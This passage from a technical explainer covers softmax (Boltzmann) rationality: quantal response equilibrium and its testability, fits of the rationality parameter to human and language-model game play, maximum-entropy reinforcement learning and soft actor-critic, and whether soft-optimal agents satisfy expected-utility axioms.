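| Nash | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Row's probability of playing heads rises and then falls as β grows, so if Row plays heads 70% of the time, β could be about 0.2 or about 5. An observer would need Column's behaviour to tell which. The back-and-forth adjustment that worked at β = 1 overshoots at β = 5 and never settles. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recommends tracing the curve of equilibria upwards from β = 0 instead.

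Noise can also move behaviour a long way from the Nash prediction. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant loses a penalty. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the Nash equilibrium both claim the lowest amount allowed. For some bonus sizes, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest claims.

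### What the original experiments fitted

McKelvey and Palfrey took data from earlier laboratory experiments and chose the β that made the observed choices most probable. One data set came from the economist Jack Ochs, whose subjects repeatedly played the game above with a prize of 4 instead of 9. The Nash probabilities of heads are then 50% for Row and 20% for Column. Turocy repeated the fits and got the same values of β, which are per US cent at 1982 prices:

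| Plays | Row heads: observed | Row heads: fitted | Column heads: observed | Column heads: fitted | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

In the first three blocks Row favours heads, as quantal response predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. The fit to the third block is very close. In the last row, both players more often chose the side that was worth less given how the other was actually playing, so they had not become perfectly rational, even though the row could be read that way.

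The model does not predict that pattern for any positive β. The method in the table gives an infinite β because the Nash point is the best match on the curve of equilibria. Another common method computes payoffs directly from the observed frequencies and gives β = 0 for the same four plays.

Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true β of 1.5. The estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside the range 1.05 to 1.88. Fits to other games gave a β of about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player and about 0.25 for one with five.

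### Whether any behaviour could contradict the model

A good fit is informative only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium cannot fit badly without strong assumptions about the noise. For any finite game, and any behaviour that gives every action some probability, some noise distribution makes that behaviour an exact quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the noise must average zero and be independent across actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action.

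For example, suppose an agent chooses between options worth 1 and 2. It values the better option correctly, but its error on the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, yet the worse option looks better 90% of the time. Changing the 0.9, and adjusting the −18 to keep the average at zero, can produce any choice frequency.

The result also applies to inferring goals. Haile and colleagues point out that if every behaviour is consistent with known payoffs, an observer cannot infer anything about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game.

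Softmax noise does restrict the model's predictions, since a single β shared by both players allows only the points along one curve. However, researchers have usually estimated a new β for each version of a game, which weakens the test. Haile and colleagues cite one study in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, and others in which a fixed distribution failed.

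An earlier draft of this objection prompted a reply from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They put the restrictions on the choice probabilities instead of the noise. A regular quantal response function satisfies four conditions:

- Interiority: every action has a probability above zero.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
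- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

Softmax satisfies all four conditions, but so do many other rules. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, the conditions require Row to play heads more than half the time and Column to do so between 10% and 50% of the time. That excludes four fifths of the possible pairs of probabilities. In Goeree and colleagues' version, where the loser of each round gets −1 instead of 0, the conditions exclude five sixths.

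The conditions also imply that Row plays heads more often when the prize for it rises. If Row did not, Column would have no reason to play heads less often, so heads would be worth more to Row than before. By responsiveness, Row would then play heads more often, which contradicts the assumption.

This reply makes noisy rationality testable again, but not softmax in particular. If each player can have a different β, the logit model can produce every pair of probabilities that the four conditions allow in this game. Monotonicity is also a substantive assumption. Suppose an agent evaluates options worth 2 and 3 almost perfectly, but its error on an option worth 1 is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. It will choose the worst option about 42% of the time and the middle one almost never.

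Comparing behaviour across games gives a stronger test, provided the noise distribution stays the same. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test of this kind that does not require a formula for the noise. With two games, the simplest case, we multiply the change in each action's expected payoff by the change in its probability and add up the results. Under quantal response the sum cannot be negative.

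### Fits to language models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, analysed 1,855 games among seven language models, all at sampling temperature 1. In their bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold for challenging the opponent's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points. A caught bluffer loses 4 points to the challenger, and a false accuser loses 2 to the accused. The researchers could estimate β for five models:

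| Model | Fitted β (95% interval) | Bluff rate with a number of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 73% |

The narrow intervals do not make these estimates good measures of rationality. In these fits, Pechon-Elkins and Chun assumed a fixed rule for each model's beliefs about its opponent instead of solving for an equilibrium, and they used a utility formula that does not match the payoffs in the prompts. They then tested how well different accounts predicted, in held-out games, whether a model with a low number would bluff. The softmax account did little or no better than a coin flip. A constant bluff rate for each model, which ignores the payoffs, predicted better for all five models.

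In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted β was 0 for all six models with usable data. A β of 0 implies random choice, but these models cooperated in the great majority of rounds. The mismatch probably arose because the utility formula mostly favoured defection, and a positive β cannot describe a preference for the action it assigns lower utility.

A data error corrupted the remaining bluffing-game estimates. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded a default move instead. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was defection, which accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves. The first release of the study reported a β of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in that game, but this estimate reflected the software's default moves rather than the model's choices.

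Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, studied a simpler task with no opponent. Two boxes contain red and blue balls in different proportions. GPT-4o-mini is told the proportions, the prior probability of each box and the colour of a ball drawn from one of them, and guesses which box the ball came from. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, so the expected payoff of each guess is known. They ran 400 scenarios 20 times each at three sampling temperatures and fitted a logistic curve to the choices. The fitted β was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1.

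Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is consistent with quantal response. Their significance tests show that the model chose the likelier box more often as the evidence grew stronger, but not that softmax describes the choices better than another S-shaped curve would.

### Sampling temperature and payoff units

The box-and-ball results also show why a fitted β is hard to interpret. Suppose a model's logits equal k times the expected payoffs, so that k measures how sensitive the network itself is to payoffs. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, so the choices follow a softmax with β = k/T. A network with k = 2 sampled at temperature 2 has the same choice probabilities as one with k = 1 sampled at temperature 1, so choice frequencies alone can identify the ratio k/T but not k or T separately.

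Knowing the temperature solves this problem only if the logits are proportional to expected payoffs, as Huang and colleagues assume when they equate β with 1/T. If they were, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should have doubled β from 8.93 to about 17.9, but it rose to only 13.25. Either the logits were not proportional to the payoffs, or temperature affected the answers in some other way, for example through words the model sampled before giving its guess.

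Pechon-Elkins and Chun also varied the temperature, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in the bluffing game. Its bluff rates were 57%, 65%, 50% and 55% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Ten games at each setting were too few to separate the effect of temperature from the model's own preferences, and they note that this would require access to the token-level logits.

Temperature is also a poor substitute for the variety found among human players. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran Qwen 2.5 models under 360 combinations of settings and found that higher temperatures spread out the models' opening contributions to a shared pot. Human choices are spread out partly because people differ in how far ahead they reason about each other. Fitting a single β to either group would mean treating its spread as noise.

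The fitted β also depends on the units of payoff. If a researcher scores a correct guess in the box-and-ball task as 1 and a wrong one as 0, instead of 1 and −1, β doubles even though the choices are the same. In Ochs's experiment, a game point was worth 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 cents to Column. The first block's β of 1.85 for each cent is therefore 0.51 for each of Row's points and 2.06 for each of Column's. Dividing payoffs by the typical size of their differences removes the units, but an agent may still respond differently when the actual stakes change. Goeree and colleagues observe that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars.

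The wording of the prompt can change the result even when the temperature and payoffs are fixed. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote the bluffing game's instructions in formal language, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate in games against itself rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%. A fitted β therefore describes how a model behaved with a particular prompt, payoff scale and decoding setting, not a fixed trait of the model.

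## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning: softmax choice over many steps

When an agent acts over many steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent itself will do later. An agent that chooses randomly now will presumably choose randomly later too, so a model of it has to put some value on that later randomness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning counts it as a benefit. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus an entropy bonus at every step:

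E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + (1/β) H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The policy that maximises this total is the soft-optimal policy.

### The soft Bellman equation

Suppose we already know the soft value V(s′) of every state, meaning the best total of reward and bonuses that the agent can expect from there. The soft Q-value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

It includes the bonuses for all later steps but not the one for the current step. What remains is to choose the probabilities in state s that maximise Σ π(a)Q(s,a) + (1/β)H(π). This is the one-step problem with an entropy bonus, and its solution is softmax. When we substitute the softmax probabilities back into the total, it simplifies to

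V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

For Q-values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, this is log(20.1 + 7.4 + 1) = 3.35, the same total as before. The two equations together are the soft Bellman equation, and Cao and colleagues derive them this way. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent uses the largest Q-value instead of the log of the summed exponentials. The soft value is at least as large as the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most (1/β) times the log of the number of actions. It also exceeds the probability-weighted average of the Q-values, which is why the bonus conflicts with the Independence axiom.

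The soft-optimal policy can now be written as π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

### Soft value iteration

Each soft value depends on the others, so we have to solve for all of them together. Soft value iteration does this by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any guess for V, such as 0 in every state.
2. Compute every Q(s,a) from the current V.
3. Replace each V(s) with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)).
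4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing, then compute the policy.

Suppose a single state has two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0 and lead back to the same state, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The first sweep gives V = log(e + 1) = 1.31, the second gives 0.9 × 1.31 + 1.31 = 2.50, and the third gives 3.56. The values approach 13.13. The agent takes the better action 73% of the time, so 7.31 of this total is reward and 5.82 is entropy bonus. An agent that always took the better action would collect a total reward of 10.

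The method converges because each sweep brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose they differ by at most d in any state. The Q-values computed from them then differ by at most γd, because each Q-value contains γ times an average of V. Raising every Q-value by γd raises the soft value by exactly γd, and raising some of them by less raises it by no more, so the new values also differ by at most γd. If one of the guesses is the true solution, each sweep multiplies the other's largest error by at most γ, and after 50 sweeps with γ = 0.9 at most about 0.5% of that error is left. The same argument shows that there cannot be two solutions. If the task has a fixed number of steps, a single pass backwards from the last step is enough, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

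The condition that γ is below 1 matters more here than it does for ordinary optimality. Pitis considers a single state in which a safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while a risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always taking the safe action is optimal and has a value of 20. But a soft-optimal agent sometimes takes the risky action, and its entropy bonuses increase the future value that this action doubles. Below β ≈ 0.38, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution, even though the ordinary optimal value is finite.

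### The corridor and the room

An agent must choose between a corridor and a room. The corridor offers one action, worth 1, and the room offers four, worth 0.5 each. Entering either gives no reward in itself, and there is no discounting. An agent that maximises reward always chooses the corridor.

For a soft-optimal agent with β = 1, the corridor is worth 1, because a choice with only one action has no entropy. The room is worth 0.5 + log 4 = 1.89. The agent therefore enters the room with probability 0.71, although every action there gives half the corridor's reward.

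Now suppose another agent also chooses by softmax with β = 1, but uses ordinary Q-values, which include only reward. The corridor is worth 1 to it and the room 0.5, so it enters the room with probability 0.38. Its odds of entering are exp(−β/2), while those of the soft-optimal agent are four times as high at every β, because the room has four actions:

| β | Enters the room: soft-optimal | Enters the room: softmax over ordinary Q-values |
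|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The soft-optimal agent prefers the room when β is below 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77 and the corridor when β is above that. The other agent prefers the corridor at any positive β.

These are two different models of agency, though people call both Boltzmann-rational. In the ordinary model, the agent sometimes enters the room by mistake or by chance. In the soft-optimal model, the agent is partly pursuing the chance to spread its choices over several actions. The models agree for a single decision, and also over many steps if every action leads to the same amount of future entropy. Otherwise they can disagree even about which option the agent prefers. An observer who saw the soft-optimal agent enter the room 71% of the time, and assumed ordinary softmax with β = 1, would infer that the room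 pays 0.89 more than the corridor, when it actually pays 0.5 less.

The problem of near-duplicate options gets worse over many steps. The room's four actions need not differ in any way that matters, and duplicates also raise the soft value of the state that contains them, which changes choices the agent makes long before it reaches that state.

### Softmax over whole trajectories

The example has five complete paths, one worth 1 and four worth 0.5. If we apply softmax with β = 1 to the paths instead of the actions, the corridor path has probability e/(e + 4√e) ≈ 0.29, exactly the probability that the soft-optimal agent takes it. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues based a model of behaviour on this idea, which they called maximum entropy. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of any chance events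 along the way.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this model is identical to Ziebart's 2010 maximum causal entropy model when the outcome of every action is certain. The soft Bellman equation above comes from the 2010 model. When actions have random outcomes, the two models differ, and the older one gives badly wrong results.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows why. Imagine a signal at every step that comes on with probability exp(βr), where all rewards are zero or negative. The trajectory model describes what the agent probably did, given that the signal came on every time. But if everything went well, the agent was probably also lucky, so the calculation revises the probabilities of chance events along with those of actions. The resulting Q-value is

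Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

This replaces the average over next states with a soft maximum, so one very good outcome can dominate the result even if a disastrous one is just as likely.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a safe path and a risky shortcut. In a version with slightly different numbers, the safe path always gives a reward of 1, and the shortcut gives either 2 or −100 with equal probability. At β = 1 the trajectory model values the shortcut at 2 − log 2 = 1.31, and the agent takes it 58% of the time. Both figures would be the same if the possible loss were a million. Raising β makes the agent take the shortcut more often, reaching 99% of the time at β = 5. In effect, the agent can turn an even chance of the good outcome into a certainty by giving up (1/β) log 2 of reward, which no real agent can do.

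Levine corrects this by holding the chance probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy, which restores the ordinary average over next states. The shortcut is then worth −49, and at β = 1 the agent takes it with a probability of about 2 in 10^22.

The two models also differ in which entropy they count. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a whole trajectory into causal entropy, which comes from the agent's choices given what it knows when it makes them, and entropy from the unpredictability of the environment. An agent that maximises the sum has a reason to seek out highly random parts of the environment. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), using causal entropy removes this incentive.

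### How much reward the bonus costs

A soft-optimal agent gives up some reward for entropy, but there is a limit on how much. Its total of reward and bonuses is at least as high as that of the reward-maximising policy, which in turn is at least as high as that policy's reward alone. So the soft-optimal agent cannot lose more reward than it gains in bonuses. With |A| actions, the bonus at each step is at most (1/β) log|A|, and discounting multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − γ). The lost reward is therefore at most

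log|A| / (β(1 − γ))

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the bound is 13.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 10, so the bound is uninformative. At β = 10 it falls to 1.39, and it approaches zero as β grows. The actual loss is often much smaller. In the earlier example with a single state and two actions, the bound at β = 1 is 6.93 and the agent loses 2.69. At β = 10 the bound is 0.69 and the agent loses less than 0.001.

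Pitis also proves that the agent's true reward never falls as β rises. The proof compares two soft-optimal policies, a sharp one with a high β and a loose one with a low β. Each maximises the total of reward and weighted entropy, and the weight on entropy is lower for the sharp policy. If the sharp policy had more entropy than the loose one, it would need to have less reward, since the loose policy is optimal at the higher weight. The lost reward would be at least the value of the extra entropy at that weight, and so more than its value at the lower weight. The sharp policy would then not be optimal at its own weight, so it cannot have more entropy than the loose one. Its reward must therefore be at least as high, or the loose policy would have a better total at the sharp policy's weight. The argument does not depend on the formula for entropy and works for other bonuses too.

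This result applies to one agent in a fixed environment. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, Row earns about 2.6 per round when both players have β = 1, but 0.9 in the Nash equilibrium, where both are perfectly rational. Row's higher earnings come entirely from Column's errors.

### Training networks towards the soft optimum

Soft value iteration requires a list of all states and the probability of every transition. For larger problems, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues developed two methods that train neural networks from experience. In soft Q-learning (2017), a network estimates the soft Q-values. After the agent takes an action, training moves the network's estimate towards the observed reward plus γ times the soft value of the next state. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, which is hard to compute. Soft actor-critic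 (2018) therefore uses a second network, the actor, which outputs the policy directly, usually as a Gaussian distribution. Training reduces the KL divergence between the actor's policy and the softmax of the Q-values from the first network, now called the critic.

If training succeeds, the actor is as close as its form permits to the optimum for reward plus entropy, but it is not optimal for reward alone. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) demonstrates this with a task similar to the corridor and the room. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and receives 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it does.

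Going to the good state and then choosing correctly earns 2 more in reward than going to the bad state. But the correct actions in the good state cover a range of length 0.2, while in the bad state the agent can spread its choices over a range of length 2. With β = 1, the difference in entropy adds log 10 = 2.30 to the value of the bad state, which outweighs the reward. Ignoring discounting, the good state would be preferred if β were above 1.15. The exact soft optimum goes to the bad state a little under 60% of the time. The soft actor-critic network did worse, because a Gaussian has only one peak and training centred it on the actions that lead to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that does not use the maximum-entropy objective, found the good state.

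Zhang and colleagues also proved that this can happen in any decision process with continuous actions. Adding suitable intermediate states can make the soft-optimal policy at a chosen state equal to any policy, including the worst one, without changing the reward-maximising policy. More training would not help, because the misleading policy is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective.

They then compared the two methods on simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at keeping a fast vehicle on a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which demand precise actions at critical moments. It did better on three other tasks, including one in which PPO got stuck behind a wall. A network trained for reward plus entropy can earn more reward than one trained for reward alone, because the entropy bonus keeps it exploring.

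The two methods differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a modified soft actor-critic that also learns Q-values without the entropy bonus and uses them wherever the two sets of values differ greatly. This change mostly corrected the behaviour of the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not propose it as a practical method, because comparing the two sets of values across all actions is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

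Engineers can make the trained network deterministic by taking the actor's most probable action instead of sampling. This does not make it a reward maximiser, because its action probabilities were learned with the entropy bonus included. In the corridor-and-room example with β = 1, an agent that always took its most probable action would enter the room every time and earn less reward than if it had kept sampling.

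Changing β during training changes what the network is optimal for. If the designer anneals the temperature, raising β step by step, the soft optimum approaches the ordinary one, and a network that tracks it ends near the reward-maximising policy. The result depends on the final β. If training in the corridor-and-room example stops at β = 2, the agent still enters the room 60% of the time, and β would have to exceed 2.77 for it to prefer the corridor.

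Many implementations of soft actor-critic instead tune the temperature automatically to keep the policy's entropy at a chosen level. The network then maximises reward subject to a minimum entropy, and β takes whatever value enforces that minimum. In our example, requiring a total entropy of 1.5 over the two decisions gives β = 2. If all the rewards were ten times larger, tuning would give β = 0.2 and the same behaviour, whereas with a fixed β the agent would take the corridor almost every time. The β of an auto-tuned network therefore reflects the designer's entropy target and the scale of the rewards, and does not measure the agent's competence. Zhang and colleagues point out that automatic tuning also adjusts the temperature equally in all states, so it cannot make the policy more precise only in the states where precision matters.

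### An imagined adversary

The entropy bonus can describe a taste for variety, but the same mathematics also describes an agent that cares only about reward and expects someone to interfere with it. Ortega and Lee (2014) prove this equivalence for a single decision in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. The agent first commits to its action probabilities. An imaginary adversary then chooses how much to subtract from the payoff of each action, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the amount subtracted. The softmax policy does best against this adversary.

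The adversary lowers the value of an action most where the agent favours it most, relative to a starting policy. For values of 3, 2 and 0, β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, its best choice is to subtract 0.75 from the first value and add 0.25 and 2.25 to the others, which makes every action worth 2.25. The agent is therefore indifferent between its actions, as each player is in a Nash equilibrium where both randomise. If the agent always took the first action, the adversary would subtract more from its value, so randomising gives the agent some protection. Other bonuses correspond to adversaries with other penalties, and an agent with no bonus faces an adversary that cannot change the values.

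Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend this reading to many steps. They show that the soft objective equals the reward a policy would earn if an adversary saw the policy and then chose the worst reward function from a set. Functions in the set may not fall too far below the original reward, on average over the states the agent visits. A policy with more entropy protects against a larger set, so the protection is substantial only when β is fairly low.

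Eysenbach and Levine also prove a guarantee against changes in how the environment responds to actions, but to be robust for a given reward, the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic one. This training reward includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for the unpredictability of the next state, and computing it generally requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

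In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and researchers added an obstacle after training. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the deterministic policy from standard training almost always hit it. This robustness is useful, but it does not show that the network represents an adversary, because a network that only preferred variety would have the same action probabilities.

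### Behaviour without any reward

At the other extreme from ordinary optimality, the agent receives no reward and maximises only entropy, so it tries to keep as many future paths as possible open and in use. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose this as a theory of animal behaviour, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. They derive the entropy measure from three conditions: a less probable path must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the amounts from successive parts of a path must add up.

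Without rewards, β only changes the units of value. In our example the room is worth log 4 and the corridor 0, in units of 1/β, so the agent enters the room four times out of five at any β. The room loses this advantage if a KL penalty for departing from uniform choice replaces the entropy bonus, because each state's bonus then falls by the log of its number of actions. With the original rewards restored, an agent with this penalty would enter the room with probability 0.38 at β = 1, the same as an agent that applies softmax to ordinary Q-values.

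Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulated building with four rooms and a food source in a corner of each. Every step uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies and can no longer move. A dead agent has only one "action" forever, which has no entropy, so a maximum-occupancy agent avoids death without any explicit reward for survival. In the long run, this agent roamed through all four rooms. An agent that sought food, and took random actions just often enough to survive equally long, spent most of its time near a single food source. An agent that moved purely at random usually died before it had seen much of the building.

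They also allowed a separate bonus for unpredictable outcomes, which restores the part of trajectory entropy that the causal version leaves out. When they made one room's transitions random, agents with this bonus sought out the room or avoided it, depending on the discount factor.

In the maximum-occupancy agent's objective, food has value only as a way to keep moving. The agent went to the nearest food with little or no randomness when its energy was low, and wandered freely once it had eaten. To an observer who watched only the low-energy moments, it would look like a reward maximiser with a high β whose goal is food.

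## Whether a soft-optimal agent can count as an expected-utility maximiser

The Independence axiom requires the value of a choice to equal the average of its Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action. The soft value is higher because it adds an entropy bonus. For Q-values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the average is 2.64 and the soft value is 3.35. A softmax choice between two or more actions always has some entropy, so the soft value violates Independence at every such choice, as Pitis points out.

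Suppose one room contains a single button worth q, and another contains two buttons that each do the same thing as that one. The one-button room has a soft value of q, and the two-button room has a soft value of q + (log 2)/β, which is 0.69 higher at β = 1. A soft-optimal agent choosing between the rooms picks the two-button room with probability 2/3, whatever β is. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between them because the outcomes are the same.

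If the agent keeps softmax but drops the entropy bonus, it values a choice at the average value of its actions, weighted by how often it takes each one. Independence then holds, but a new option can make the agent worse off. When the only action is worth 3, the choice is worth 3. If an action worth 0 becomes available, the agent takes it about 5% of the time at β = 1, and the average falls to 2.86. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore the new action.

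Researchers have proposed several ways to reconcile random choice with expected utility, or at least to explain the departure from it. They disagree about what the agent values and where the randomness comes from.

### An ordinary utility, pursued with errors

The simplest proposal is that the agent has an ordinary utility function and sometimes fails to maximise it. Its preferences then satisfy independence, and softmax describes only its mistakes. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) derives a KL penalty like Ortega and Braun's from a cap on how much an expected-utility agent can deliberate. The weight 1/β then reflects that cap rather than the agent's preferences.

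We could test this reading by offering the agent a device that always takes the best action. With values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the device would raise the agent's expected value from 2.64 to 3. An agent that makes errors, but can think this one decision through, should give up as much as 0.36 to get it. For an agent that values its own entropy, the sum of expected value and entropy would fall from 3.35 to 3, so it would have to be compensated by at least 0.35 to accept.

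Error can reasonably explain the behaviour of an agent that applies softmax to ordinary Q-values, but it does not fit soft-optimal behaviour over many steps. Mistakes could explain why the soft-optimal agent sometimes enters the room instead of the higher-reward corridor. But at β = 1 the agent usually enters the room, and mistakes could explain that only if they systematically favoured the worse option, in which case softmax would no longer describe them.

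### A reward that depends on the policy

Another proposal treats the entropy bonus as part of the reward. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), so we can define an augmented reward of r − (1/β) log π(a|s) and say that the agent exactly maximises the expected sum of augmented rewards. In our example, the augmented values of the three actions under the softmax policy are 3 + 0.35, 2 + 1.35 and 0 + 3.35. All three equal 3.35, so the agent appears to be randomising between tied actions, as expected-utility theory allows.

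The ties last only while the agent keeps randomising. If it starts taking the first action every time, that action's augmented value drops from 3.35 to 3, although the outcome is the same. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, but this reward also depends on how likely the agent was to bring the outcome about.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. It lists reward minus a function of the policy's own probabilities separately from the expected value of a function of trajectories. The two differ even when the agent makes only one choice. Expected value is linear in the action probabilities, so a mixture of two actions can't have a higher value than the better action. An entropy bonus gives an even mixture of two equally good actions a higher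 value than either action alone.

We could count a soft-optimal agent as an expected-utility maximiser by redefining an outcome to include the policy that produced it, such as "got coffee, having chosen it with probability 0.7". But then every agent would maximise some utility function, for instance one that assigns 1 to following its actual policy and 0 to following any other, so calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser would no longer rule out any behaviour.

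### Chance and choice

Pitis keeps both Independence and the entropy bonus by restricting Independence to randomness that the environment imposes on the agent. Pitis argues that making a choice itself can be worth more to the agent than a lottery with the same odds, because the agent could still change its mind. With values of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the bonus makes the choice worth 0.71 more than the lottery.

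To make this precise, Pitis defines a base prospect as a state together with a deterministic plan, so that all the randomness comes from the environment. The axioms are:

- Expected utility: the agent's preferences over lotteries between base prospects satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including Independence.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them by the expected value of what follows.
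- IIA for policies: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- IIA for values: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
- Monotonicity: better actions have higher probabilities, and raising an action's Q-value never lowers the value of the choice.

Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply the ordinary Bellman relation for deterministic plans. Pitis also assumes that the relation holds when the agent will choose randomly in the next state. Under these assumptions, an agent with at least three actions and discount factors below 1 satisfies IIA and monotonicity if and only if, for some β > 0, its policy is softmax, this policy maximises expected value plus 1/β times entropy, and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

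The softmax form follows from IIA for policies, by the argument about odds and differences in value given earlier. The new part of the proof derives the bonus. Let f(p) be the value that the agent loses when it can no longer take an action that it takes with probability p. With two actions, the choice is worth q₁ + f(π₂), because without action 2 only action 1 is left. By the same reasoning it is worth q₂ + f(π₁). Setting these equal and using the softmax odds gives

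f(π₁) − f(π₂) = q₁ − q₂ = (1/β) log(π₁/π₂)

With three actions, we can start from action 1 and add the other two in either order, and the total must be the same both ways:

f(π₂/(1 − π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1 − π₂)) + f(π₂)

The fractions are the probability of action 2 before action 3 is added and the probability of action 3 before action 2 is added. The function f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p) satisfies both equations.

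Pitis shows that no other function does by considering the difference h between f and this solution. The two-action equation implies that h(p) = h(1 − p), and monotonicity rules out jumps. Suppose h had a maximum M above zero at some probability p₀. Putting the probabilities p₀ and p₀(1 − p₀) into the three-action equation makes the left side 2M, so both terms on the right must equal M, and one of them is h at p₀(1 − p₀). Repeating the step gives ever smaller probabilities at which h equals M. But h approaches 0 as the probability does, so it can't have such a maximum. The same argument excludes a minimum below zero, so h is zero everywhere.

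In our example with β = 1, action 1 alone is worth 3. Adding action 2, which the agent would choose 26.9% of the time if only these two were available, raises the value by 0.31. Adding action 3, which the agent would choose 3.5% of the time from all three, raises it by another 0.04, to 3.35. If action 3 is added first, it raises the value by 0.05, and action 2 then raises it by 0.30. The total is the average value plus the entropy, although entropy appears in none of the axioms. Substituting this total into the Bellman relation gives the soft Bellman equation.

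Valuing choices at their plain average violates IIA for values. If all the actions are equally good, removing one does not change the average, yet that action's probability is 1/2 when there are two actions and 1/10 when there are ten. A strict maximiser satisfies the axiom except at ties, but it violates monotonicity because it gives the second-best and worst actions the same probability, zero. Pitis therefore treats the choice between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

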